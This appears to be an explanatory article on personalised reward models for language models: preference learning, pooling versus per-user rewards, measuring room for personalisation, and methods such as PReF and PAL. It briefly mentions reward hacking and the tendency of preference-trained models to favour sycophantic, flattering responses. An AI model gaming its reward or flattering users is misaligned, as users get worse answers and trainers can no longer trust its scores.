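# Personalised reward models: do they make language model responses better for individual users?

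## Personalised reward models and what counts as a gain

A personalised reward model predicts which of several language model answers a particular person would prefer. Developers can use those predictions to steer the language model towards answers that suit that person, such as shorter or blunter ones, or ones with fewer tables. This extends the usual way of training chatbots, in which a company trains a single reward model on many people's pooled judgements. Most research on personalised reward models has measured how well they predict a person's choices. Whether that person then gets better answers is a separate question that is harder to test.

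### Training on preferences

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and choosing among the likely ones. Training on a huge amount of text makes it fluent, but its answers are not always useful, so developers also train it on human preferences. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure in three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers. Next, they collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response in each pair a person preferred, and use these preference pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores any response. Finally, they adjust the first model, now called the policy, so that it writes responses with higher scores.

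The step from choices to scores relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them two at a time. Write r(x, A) for the reward of response A to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding ten to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

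In the last step, developers train the policy to maximise its expected reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved. Without this penalty, a policy can drift towards odd responses that score well but help nobody. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes it as a continuing problem.

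Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), do not use a separate reward model. DPO uses the preference pairs to change the policy's weights directly. It still has an implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability before training, plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. The problem with pooling, described next, therefore affects DPO as well.

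### What pooling does when people disagree

The formula above has no term for the person who made the choice, so it assumes that every user has the same probability of preferring A on any given pair. Li and colleagues call this the assumption of preference uniformity. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), a single Bradley-Terry model treats differences between users as noise around a shared ranking.

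Suppose 100 users ask the same question, which can get a short or a long answer. Sixty always prefer the short answer and forty always prefer the long one. A reward model trained on their pooled judgements, 60% of which favour the short answer, scores that answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A policy that always writes the higher-scoring answer would satisfy 60 users. With a perfect reward model for each user, it would satisfy all 100.

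Training can magnify a small lead of 0.41. Under the penalised objective, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales. If the starting model writes short and long answers equally often and β is 0.1, the short answer ends up with 98% of the probability. Setting β to 1 would restore a 60–40 mix, but the policy would still have no information about who is asking. The long answers would go to people at random, and on average only 52 of the 100 would get what they want.

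Li and colleagues prove in general that, for a single pair, the pooled reward reproduces the vote share, which makes it a form of majority voting. They also prove that the pooled estimate is further from the minority's true preferences than from the majority's. In the example, the estimate is 0.6, which is off by 0.4 for the people who want short answers and by 0.6 for the others. With a 90–10 split, the errors would be 0.1 and 0.9.

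Majority voting doesn't quite describe pooled training when there are three or more responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, shows that pooled Bradley-Terry training behaves like the Borda rule, a voting method in which an option earns a point for every rival that each voter ranks below it. If a medium-length answer is added, the sixty might rank the answers short, medium, long, and the forty might rank them medium, long, short. Medium would then earn 140 points, short 120 and long 40, so pooling would favour medium, a compromise that 60 of the 100 users rank second to short.

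A personalised reward model also takes the user as an input. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) write the reward as r(x, y, u), the score of response y to prompt x for user u. The Bradley-Terry formula is the same, except that each user has a separate set of scores. Researchers fit this reward in several ways, from training a whole model for each person to learning only a few numbers for each.

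In real cases, the gain is usually smaller than the 40 extra users in the example, because people agree about many things. Li and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to assume uniform preferences about factuality and safety. Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between how well a pooled reward predicts people's choices and how consistent those people are in their own choices. Where that gap is small, even an excellent personal reward can predict their choices only slightly better than the pooled one.

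### From a judgement to a better response

A personal reward model affects its user indirectly. The user judges some responses, those judgements train the reward model, the reward model guides the policy, and the user then judges the policy's responses. A gain can be lost at any of these steps.

People's judgements of chatbots are often inconsistent. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people talked to four chatbots at once, then rated and ranked them. They ranked their highest-rated chatbot first in only 68.8% of trials. This inconsistency limits how well any reward model can predict people's choices.

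A personal reward model may be worse than a pooled one because one person supplies so little data. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested this on PRISM, a collection of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They had about 15 judgements from each user who was absent from the main training, and held some of these back for the test. The better of two pooled models gave the preferred response the higher score in 64.5% of the held-back pairs. Seven personal methods did so in between 49% and 63% of them.

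An accurate reward model can also fail to improve responses because of the method used to steer the policy. One common technique, Best-of-N, has the policy write N responses and shows the user the one with the highest reward. If all N are long, even a perfect reward model can't provide a short answer to a user who prefers one. Another technique, reward-guided decoding, adds reward scores to the policy's token probabilities as it writes, so a reward model trained on finished responses has to score unfinished ones. When Rezk and colleagues used this technique to generate research paper titles, some reward models whose accuracy differed by nearly 20 points produced almost identical output.

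A test that uses the same reward model to steer responses and to grade them is close to worthless. Rezk and colleagues used each reward model to grade the responses it had helped to produce. One pooled model, GenARM, scored its own steered titles above the unsteered ones in at least 99.8% of cases. Yet at three of the four policy sizes, the steered titles shared slightly less wording with the titles researchers had actually written than the unsteered ones did.

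The user's own verdict is much better evidence, but people tend to favour sycophantic responses, which agree with or flatter them when the situation calls for correction or doubt. A reward model that accurately predicts their choices will therefore give these responses high scores.

A downstream gain is an improvement in the responses a user receives, not in the reward model's predictions. Some benchmarks now try to measure both. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), for example, the policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, the reward model picks one, and a separate language model grades the pick against criteria specific to that user. The benchmark ranks reward models by these grades and compares the result with their ranking by prediction accuracy.

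### A gain over what?

Whether a personalised reward model improves responses can also depend on what it is compared with. Suppose that the unmodified model always gives the 100 users in the earlier example long answers, which satisfies 40 of them. Steering it with a pooled reward shifts it to short answers and satisfies 60, while a perfect personal reward satisfies all 100. The personal reward then gains 60 users over the unmodified model but only 40 over the pooled reward. The other 20 come from learning what most people like, which requires no knowledge of any individual. If each user could instead enter a preferred answer length in the settings, and the software added it to the prompt, a model that followed the instruction would also satisfy all 100. The personal reward would gain nothing over that model.

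Anyone who claims a gain from personalised rewards should report how the responses compare with those from the unmodified model, the same model with a pooled reward, and the same model with information about the user in its prompt (in-context personalisation).

The easiest test for a personalised reward model to pass is a comparison with only the unmodified model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports that real users preferred its personalised responses to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. This is a downstream gain, but the figure does not show how much of it came from fitting each person, since steering towards a single reward pooled across users might also have beaten the defaults.

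The pooled comparator deals with this, as long as the policy, training data and steering method stay the same. It is a stronger baseline than it may seem, because a pooled reward still depends on the prompt. As Kirk and colleagues point out, different people ask different things, so a pooled model can pick up some of their differences from the questions alone. In Kirk and colleagues' human trial, most of the advantage over the unmodified model came from training on everybody's preferences.

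Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how much knowing the user adds to knowing the prompt. Someone who usually likes detail may want one sentence today, and this will often be clear from the prompt. The researchers fitted a model of people's tastes to about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous responses, and used it to predict how well a system would do if it chose among responses from ten language models. Against always showing the response from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model of the ten, the predicted win rate was 54% when the system chose by prompt alone and 65% when it chose by prompt and user.

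On these figures, knowing the user accounts for most of the total gain. However, the win rates are predictions from a fitted model, not people's judgements. The 65% figure is also based on full knowledge of each user's tastes; in a simulation with 40 choices per user, Fradkin and colleagues recovered 58% of the extra value.

They also tested the in-context comparator, and the result makes the case for a separate selection step look weaker. On a subset of 100 prompts, they described the user's preferences to Gemini 2.5 Pro in plain words. The resulting responses beat its ordinary ones in 68% of predicted comparisons, against 65% for picking the best of ten models' responses for each user. The margin is small and depends heavily on how much users value links. Still, a few sentences of instruction did about as well as generating ten responses and choosing one.

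Most of the personalisation people already have is also in-context. Kirk and colleagues note that deployed assistants typically personalise by adding information about the user to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that condenses many conversations into a summary, which supplies context for new ones. Google says that Gemini analyses a prompt alongside the user's instructions, past chats and data from connected apps. Claude generates a memory from the user's chats, by default on Anthropic's consumer plans. In each case, the model reads the information as text. Because many users already have these features, a personal reward model that beats an assistant with no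 memory may not improve on what they have.

### What "harming other users" can mean

Personalisation may also leave other people worse off. This could mean any of three different problems, and evidence about one is of little use in assessing the other two.

Responses can improve on average while getting worse for some users. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) trained a separate reward model for each user on several writing tasks. On product reviews, the personal rewards tracked quality slightly better on average than a pooled reward did. But for five of the twenty users (25%), the personal model gave every response nearly the same score, so it was no help in choosing one. The pooled model did not have this problem for any user. The sample is small, and Zhang and He measured quality by overlap with the users' own writing. Pooling also leaves some users worse off, such as the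 forty people who wanted long answers.

Depending on the design, one user's feedback can also change a model that everyone shares. In the method that Kirk and colleagues tested, training adjusts the shared model's weights together with a set of numbers for each user, and also fits a generic profile for new users. One person's ratings can therefore affect the responses other users see. Shenfeld and colleagues learn the shared part first and then hold it fixed, so a new user's answers change only that user's own numbers. Prompt-based systems can also use one person's data to change a shared model. For example, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off.

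A response can also affect people who take no part in the conversation. Someone who asks for help with a complaint about a colleague may prefer a draft that exaggerates. The colleague never rates the drafts, and r(x, y, u) has no term for anyone but the user. A pooled reward has no term for the colleague either, but it does include other people's opinions. If 95 of 100 raters dislike the exaggerated draft, its pooled score will fall, while a reward fitted to one of the other five will score it higher.

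## Finding out whether users disagree enough to personalise

Before fitting any personal reward models, a developer can estimate the most that personalisation could gain. This is the difference between how often a pooled reward model already predicts a user's choices and how often the best possible model could. If the difference is only about a percentage point, there is little reason to personalise.

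### Disagreement and inconsistency

Suppose again that 60 of 100 users pick a short answer and 40 pick a long one. The same votes could arise if 60 users always want short answers and 40 always want long ones, or if all 100 lean weakly towards short answers and each picks one six times in ten. In the first case, perfect personal rewards would raise prediction accuracy from 60% to 100%. In the second, they would add nothing, because "short" is the best guess for every user and is right 60% of the time.

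Asking everyone again would separate the two cases. People with fixed tastes would repeat their choices every time, while people with the weak leaning would do so only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that real judgements range from stable preferences to choices with no preference behind them. It urges researchers to find out where a judgement falls in this range before deciding how to combine it with other people's.

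The same arithmetic gives a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose a user has a favourite in every pair and picks it 90% of the time. Two judgements of the same pair will agree 82% of the time, because both go to the favourite in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both go against it in 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If the lapses are random, no model can predict them, so the best a model can do is pick the favourite every time and be right 90% of the time. If a pooled reward already reaches 85%, personalising can add at most 5 points, rather than the 15 that a ceiling of 100% would suggest.

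More generally, let p be the probability that the user picks the usual favourite, and let q be the share of pairs in which the pooled reward gives that favourite the higher score. Then

room = (2p − 1)(1 − q).

The second factor is how often the user's taste differs from the pooled reward. The first factor reduces that figure to allow for the user's inconsistency. In the example, p is 0.9 and q is about 0.94, so the product is 0.05. If a user chooses at random (p = 0.5), personalising can't improve on the pooled reward, however often the pooled reward is wrong.

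Nobody can observe p directly, but a developer can measure a, the rate at which repeated judgements agree, and work backwards:

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

This assumes the user is equally consistent on every pair. If some pairs are easy and the user chooses at random on others, the true ceiling is lower than the formula gives, though never lower than a.

### How consistent real users are

Few studies have asked people to judge the same chatbot responses twice, and those that have found less consistency than the example assumes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better"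 and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

A repeat rate of 68% implies an accuracy ceiling between 68% and 80%. The sample was small, at ten people. Switching to "about the same" counted as a failure to agree, so a forced choice might have produced a higher repeat rate. But the researchers chose pairs with substantial differences, and people may well be less consistent about ordinary pairs, whose responses are often more alike.

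Room for personalisation counts every pair equally, whether the user finds one response "much" better or only "slightly" better. But five points of room from strong preferences would be worth more to users than five points from weak ones.

In the PRISM-X experiment, participants' ratings and rankings often failed to match even though they came from the same sitting, so changes in taste over weeks or months can't explain the mismatches. People's general preferences seem steadier. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the instructions for an ideal AI model that they had written two years earlier, and 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. People easily agree with their own words, though 46.8% edited them when given the chance. Someone can consistently want balanced answers, for example, but be inconsistent in judging which of two answers is more balanced. A developer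 would then need many judgements to identify the preference.

### The pooled side of the gap

The other figure, the accuracy of the pooled reward, can also mislead. If a model has to give every user the same answer on a pair, it agrees with the most users by choosing the response the majority prefers. So no model that doesn't know who is asking can beat the average accuracy of a majority vote. A trained pooled reward usually scores below that limit, because it has to predict votes on pairs it has never seen.

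A weak pooled model makes personalisation look more promising than it is. Suppose that in the earlier example a majority vote would match the user 88% of the time, against 85% for the pooled reward. Three of the five points of possible improvement could then come from a better pooled model, perhaps one with more training data, and only the other two would require knowing the user.

Majority votes also help to find the users whom pooling serves worst. Dong and colleagues check how often the majority verdict matches each user's own choice, and they call anyone below 50% a minority user. A coin toss would predict that user's choices better than the majority verdict does. The average room across users can hide minority users. If nine users have 2 points of room each and the tenth has 50, the average is 6.8.

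With few judges, a majority vote overstates how well pooled preferences match each user's, because the user's own vote helps decide the result. If five people all chose by tossing coins, each would match the majority 69% of the time. Leaving the user out of the vote removes this effect.

### Three datasets compared

Dong and colleagues applied these measures to three datasets, then tested eight methods on each, ranging from a single pooled reward model to a separate one for every user. All the methods that train a reward model started from LLaMA-2-7B. The team measured reward accuracy with different amounts of training data. They also checked results for individual users, including newcomers with as few as 30 preference pairs, and looked for losses of safety and reasoning ability.

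P-SOUPS is a synthetic dataset whose users differ along three dimensions (expertise, informativeness and style), each with two opposite preferences. A language model was instructed to write responses that suit particular combinations of these preferences. TL;DR consists of Reddit posts, each with two summaries that people compared. Dong and colleagues kept only the five annotators who had judged the most comparisons. PersonalLLM has open-ended prompts with responses from several language models. Its users are simulated, in this comparison with eight existing reward models.

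| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated | 5 people | 8 simulated |
| Items with any disagreement | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Items where at least 30% of users oppose the majority | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| Majority-vote accuracy, lowest to highest user | 0.51–0.59 | 0.81–0.87 | 0.33–0.93 |
| Consistency of each user | perfect | not measured | perfect |

The share of items with any disagreement is a poor guide by itself, because one dissenter is enough for an item to count and larger groups are more likely to contain one. In PersonalLLM, 87% of items show some disagreement but only 16% meet the stricter measure, so on most items one or two of the eight users dissent.

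Majority-vote accuracy is more useful. In P-SOUPS, the majority vote predicts each user's preferences little better than a coin toss. Because these users are perfectly consistent, personalisation could improve accuracy by up to 41 to 49 points, depending on the user. None of them counts as a minority user, even though pooling predicts all of their preferences poorly. In PersonalLLM, the possible improvement ranges from 7 points for the most conventional user to 67 for the least. The least conventional user agrees with the majority only a third of the time, and Dong and colleagues found that the pooled reward model failed to capture this user's preferences.

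TL;DR is the only one of the three with real people, and nobody knows the highest accuracy possible on it. Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency probably does not exceed 0.9, based on the reliability scores that survey researchers consider desirable, which are not quite the same as a limit on accuracy. If the limit were 90%, there would be 3 to 9 points of room for improvement. The true figure may be somewhat larger, because with five annotators each person's own vote raises their agreement with the majority.

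Personalisation helped more where there was more room for improvement, and it helped most on P-SOUPS. On TL;DR, the method that retrieved a user's past choices and put them in the prompt did worse than the others, which all performed about equally well. Where users disagreed strongly, the gap between methods reached 36%. Three datasets are too few to establish how closely gains follow room, and some link is expected anyway because no method can gain more than the room allows. The TL;DR result is more useful to a developer because it involved real people and a narrow task, and personal rewards had almost nothing to add there.

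### What simulated users can show

Much of the research on personalised reward models relies on simulated users, because they are cheap and don't get tired. Researchers build them in two main ways.

One is to blend existing reward models. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, collected eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts and scored them all with ten reward models. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, and that user's reward for a response is the weighted sum of the ten scores:

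R_i(x, y) = w_1·RM_1(x, y) + … + w_10·RM_10(x, y).

The researchers choose how much users disagree by setting α, which controls how varied the randomly drawn weights are. When α is very small, nearly every user has the preferences of just one of the ten reward models, and when it is large, all users have much the same mixture of the ten and so similar preferences.

The other way is to give a language model a persona and ask which response that person would prefer. This tends to produce too little variety. When Zollo and colleagues gave a reward model 1,000 personas, more than half of the personas chose the same response on close to 90% of prompts. With 1,000 users made from blends, more than half agreed on only about half of the prompts. Neither figure comes from real people's choices, and Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their users closely resemble humans.

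A test named after a dataset of real people may use simulated users. Shenfeld and colleagues report results on PRISM, but their test uses preferences generated by GPT-4o rather than the ratings PRISM's participants gave. GPT-4o simulated the 1,500 participants from their survey profiles and chose between responses written to contrast with each other. Fifty simulated users judged each pair, for about 110,000 judgements in all.

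Simulated users are useful for checking whether a method can recover a taste known to exist, and for comparing methods under identical conditions. But it follows from the formula for room that they are a poor guide to how much real people would gain.

First, a fixed reward function is perfectly consistent, so p is 1 and the factor 2p − 1 is also 1. For a real user with p of 0.8, the factor is only 0.6. Making that user perfectly consistent would increase the room for personalisation by two thirds with no change in taste. It would also make their preferences easier to learn, since one in five of the real user's judgements goes against their usual preference.

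Designing simulated users to disagree matters more. In the worked example, the pooled reward agreed with the user's favourite on about 94% of pairs. Agreement falls to about 55% if researchers design users to want opposite things and write responses that differ in exactly those ways, as in P-SOUPS. If those users are also perfectly consistent, the room for improvement from personalisation grows from 5 points to 45. A method that captured half of that room would gain 22 points in the simulation and between 2 and 3 with the real user.

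Testing on blended users also favours personal reward models that represent each user as a weighted mixture of shared parts. Blended users are built that way, but real people may not fit that structure.

### Judgements from real people

PRISM is the best-known collection of real judgements linked to individuals. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Participants wrote their own prompts, saw up to four responses from different language models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The sample leans towards White, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

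PRISM's design suits the study of what different people ask about, but it makes it hard to measure how much room there is for personalisation. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people almost never judged the same pair of responses, and nobody can count how often they disagree. The typical participant supplied only 19 comparisons. The models also had instructions to stay within 50 words, partly to keep length from swaying the ratings, so PRISM provides little evidence about who likes long answers, one of the most obvious things to personalise.

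Some researchers filter such data to find the cases most worth personalising. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) filtered PRISM and comparisons from the Arena website. It kept users with at least five preference pairs, prompts that GPT-4o-mini considered suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five language model judges disagreed. This left only 131 of 13,383 Arena users.

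A method's gain on the filtered data therefore can't be taken as its gain across all users. It's also unclear whether the filter finds differences in taste. Language models may disagree about a pair because its two responses are about equally good, and people are least consistent on such pairs. Ryan and colleagues reduced this problem for PRISM by dropping pairs with nearly equal ratings. Even so, an ordinary pooled reward model trained on the full unfiltered data predicted the remaining PRISM choices better than the three existing personalised methods they tried (62–64% against 54–58%).

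Community Alignment, a dataset that Meta released in 2025, fills part of the gap that PRISM leaves. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). The median participant made 67 comparisons, more than three times as many as in PRISM. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can directly count disagreements between real people. This overlap doesn't show how consistent each person is, because measuring that requires the same person to judge the same pair twice.

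### The responses on offer

How much people seem to disagree also depends on the responses they can choose from. If every response is secular in tone, a religious user and a secular one may pick the same response and appear to agree. Zhang and colleagues tested for this using two dimensions from research on world values: traditional against secular-rational values, and survival (an emphasis on security) against self-expression. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses written to differ along such lines. Tastes varied widely within every country but hardly at all between countries, at least on everyday prompts, so a user's nationality would be a poor substitute for that user's own judgements.

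Language models varied much less. When the researchers drew four responses from a model in the usual way, the set contained one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Models trained on PRISM's original responses to favour a particular value beat their untrained versions about half the time, no better than chance. With the more varied responses, they won roughly 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o, not people, chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn a preference from varied responses, but not how many users hold it.

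Varied responses can also exaggerate the demand for personalisation. One of the four options in the survey was an ordinary response from Llama 3.3, which had not been told to express any particular values. Participants chose it 61% of the time in the United States, slightly more than half the time in Italy and France, 45% of the time in Brazil and 35% in India. The main analysis of how much people's values differ excludes these choices. Many people with different values were apparently content with the same default answer, and a pooled reward would have served them well enough in those cases.

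A developer who already has users can avoid most of these problems with a pilot study. The pairs should come from the language model that the personal reward will steer, and should be as varied as that model can produce in normal use. Several users should judge each pair, and each user should judge some pairs again a few days later. Many repeats are needed because small samples give a very uncertain ceiling. At the worked example's 82% agreement, 75 repeats would fix the ceiling only to within about 5 points either way, a margin of error as large as the room itself. Narrowing that margin to 2 points would take around 550 repeats, which a developer could get only by combining many users and estimating their average room.

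## Fitting a reward model to one user from few judgements

Even when users' preferences differ enough for personalisation to help, a developer still has to learn each user's taste, usually from very few judgements, whereas a reward model pooled across users can learn from hundreds of thousands. Most methods compensate by using everyone's judgements to learn what they can, such as which qualities people tend to disagree about, so that only a little is left to learn from each user. The methods differ in what they share across users, what they store for each user, and what they have to do when a new user arrives.

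### Separate models and user embeddings

The most direct method is to train a separate reward model on each user's judgements alone, starting each one from the same pretrained language model. The developer has to store a full set of weights per user, about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes per parameter, and run new training for every new user. This method prevents other people's tastes from distorting a user's model, but also prevents the model from learning from their judgements. In tests on simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues needed more than 500 preference pairs from one user before such a model reached its full accuracy.

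A cheaper option is to train one model for everybody and tell it who is asking. The crudest version puts a user ID in front of the prompt. Li and colleagues instead learn a user embedding, a list of numbers that the model reads along with the prompt and that training adjusts for each person. When Dong and colleagues tested this idea as a reward model, they minimised the average of

loss = −α · log P(A preferred to B | x, u) − (1 − α) · log P(A preferred to B | x, u₀).

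Here A is the response the user chose, u is that user's embedding, and u₀ is a generic embedding shared by all users. The first term trains the model to predict the choice using the user's own embedding, and the second trains it to predict the same choice using the generic one. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary pooled training, while setting it to 1 removes the second term, which encourages the model to learn what users have in common.

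The developer stores one embedding per user, which takes up almost no space. A new user can start with u₀, which gives roughly the pooled reward. Personalising the reward for that user requires fitting a new embedding, and Dong and colleagues note that the method has no built-in way to do this from little data.

### Inferring a taste from past choices

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduces variational preference learning (VPL), which removes the training run for new users. All users share an encoder and a reward model. The encoder turns some of a user's past choices into a latent variable, z, a short list of numbers that summarises the person's taste. The reward model then scores responses given z. Developers train the two together on many users' choices so that z helps predict what each user will choose. To add a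 user, the developer runs the encoder on that person's first few choices and stores the resulting z.

This is quick, but the results depend on how well the encoder generalises to users who weren't in its training data. Collecting more judgements from the user may also help little. When Shenfeld and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users, its score rose from 78% with 5 judgements to 80% with 10, and was still 80% with 20.

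*PAL* (2024), short for Pluralistic Alignment Framework, represents a user as an ideal point. The idea is much older than language models: *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces it to political science and psychometrics. PAL places users and responses in the same learned space and predicts that a user will choose whichever response is nearer. To save data, it builds each user's point from K shared prototypes:

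a_i = w_i1 p_1 + … + w_iK p_K,

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The prototypes and the space are common to everyone, so a new user needs only K weights.

An ideal point can represent a preference for a moderate amount of some quality. If a user's ideal level of detail is 0.5, a response at 0.5 beats both a sketchy one at 0.1 and an exhaustive one at 0.9. But because each user's point is a weighted average of the prototypes, PAL can't place anyone outside the region the prototypes enclose, a drawback for people with unusual tastes. VPL and PAL remain the usual baselines for newer methods, but in recent comparisons on real users' choices, neither has clearly beaten a pooled reward model.

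### A weighted sum of shared rewards

Suppose people's disagreements about responses mostly come down to a few qualities, such as how detailed or how warm a response is. A developer could train one model to score those qualities and then learn only how much each user cares about each. The reward for user i is

r_i(x, y) = λ_i · φ(x, y) = λ_i1 φ_1(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y).

φ(x, y) is a list of J base scores for response y to prompt x, the same for every user. λ_i is user i's list of J weights, which can be negative. The Bradley-Terry formula then depends only on the difference in base scores:

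P(user i prefers A to B) = σ( λ_i · (φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)) ).

Suppose there are two base scores, detail and warmth, and response A scores (0.8, 0.1) while response B scores (0.3, 0.9). One user has weights (1.2, −0.4), so they like detail and slightly dislike warmth. A's reward is 1.2 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.92 and B's is 1.2 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0, so this user prefers A with probability σ(0.92) = 0.715. Another user, with weights (0.2, 1.0), cares mostly about warmth. For them the rewards are 0.26 and 0.96, and they prefer A with probability σ(−0.70) = 0.33. With equal numbers of each kind of user, A would win about 52% of the time, and a pooled reward would score the two responses almost equally.

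**Learning the base scores.** In practice, the developer doesn't know in advance which qualities matter. Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization), learns them from a table of choices. Each row is a user, each column is a pair of responses, and each entry is 1 if the user preferred the first response and 0 if not. If many users make similar choices and others make the opposite ones, one number per user and one per pair can reproduce much of the table. A second number for each can capture a second pattern of disagreement, and so on up to J numbers.

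Finding the weights and base scores is a matrix factorisation problem, which is awkward because both are unknown. The model's predictions depend only on their product, so multiplying every base score by ten and dividing every weight by ten leaves the predictions unchanged. Training from different random starts may produce quite different solutions, some of them useless.

PReF therefore begins with singular value decomposition, which finds the J patterns that best reproduce a table. This gives a first estimate of every user's weights and every pair's difference in base scores. Next, PReF trains a neural network to produce these base scores from the text of the prompt and response, so that it can score responses nobody has judged. Finally, it adjusts the network and the weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights to control the scale.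 When Shenfeld and colleagues left out either the decomposition or the penalty, results varied much more between training runs.

The base scores have no names, so the researchers gave GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and asked how they differed. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to traits the researchers had built into their simulated users. On simulated PRISM users with 40 judgements each, using more than six base scores brought little improvement.

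Building the table is also PReF's main practical difficulty, because several users have to judge the same pairs. PRISM lacks this overlap, but Community Alignment has it for some prompts.

Once the base scores are fixed, a new user needs only J weights. Ordinary logistic regression can find them, and it has a single best solution, which avoids the instability of the first stage. Suppose a new user starts with weights of (0, 0) and picks A over B in the example above, where the base scores differ by (0.5, −0.8). One step of gradient ascent, with a step size of 1, moves the weights by half that difference, to (0.25, −0.4), and raises the predicted probability of choosing A from 50% to 61%.

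But this one choice doesn't show whether the user likes detail, dislikes warmth, or both. Asking the user to choose between a detailed, warm response and a vague, cold one would help, because someone who likes detail will tend to pick the first and someone who merely dislikes warmth will pick the second. Another choice between a detailed, cold response and a vague, warm one would add little.

**Choosing the next question.** PReF finds such questions by calculation. Write d for the difference in base scores between two responses. After each answer, PReF updates a matrix

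H = Σ σ′(λ · d_s) d_s d_sᵀ + βI,

where the sum runs over the questions asked so far, σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. H records how much the answers have revealed about each direction of taste. The next question should be the one with the largest dᵀH⁻¹d, which means the one whose answer is hardest to predict from what is already known about the weights. In the example, with β at 0.1, the uncertainty (as a variance) is about three times as large along the direction (0.8, 0.5) as along (0.5, −0.8). The best next pair is therefore one that differs in detail and warmth together. PReF has the language model write a pair to fit.

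In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones. On simulated users, five answers were enough to beat a pooled reward, and PReF needed about a twenty-fifth of the data that a separate model did. With 5, 10 and 20 answers, PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85%, while PAL scored 56%, 59% and 61%. The paper's text describes these scores as a measure of how well the reward ranks pairs, but the table's caption calls them win rates. Each simulated user had two traits from a short list, so a weighted sum was likely to suit them. The researchers also fitted weights to real people from 15 answers each, using base scores learned from simulated users.

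### How many raters, and how many judgements from each?

Other teams proposed the same weighted sum at about the same time. *LoRe* (2025) calls it low-rank reward modelling and reports that it adapts to unseen users better than earlier methods. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) adds a theoretical result that helps a developer decide whom to ask for judgements.

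Suppose m raters each make n judgements. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a model's error on these judgements and its error across the whole population of users. Apart from a smaller term, the bound is proportional to

√( (W/n + B) / m ),

where W measures how much the error varies among one rater's judgements and B measures how much the average error varies between raters. More judgements per rater shrink only the W part. Even with unlimited data from each of 100 raters, the B part remains, because those 100 people may not be typical.

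If W and B are equal and the budget is 10,000 judgements, the bound is about seven times smaller with 10,000 raters giving one judgement each than with 100 raters giving 100 each. But a small gap doesn't guarantee a small error, and a single judgement gives very little information about a rater's own weights, so a developer would probably want many raters with at least a few judgements each.

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties, such as length and the number of adverbs. With 10 judgements from a new user, it predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same 10 judgements in their prompts, did no better than chance. Both are old models, and inferring a liking for adverbs from ten examples is an unusual task.

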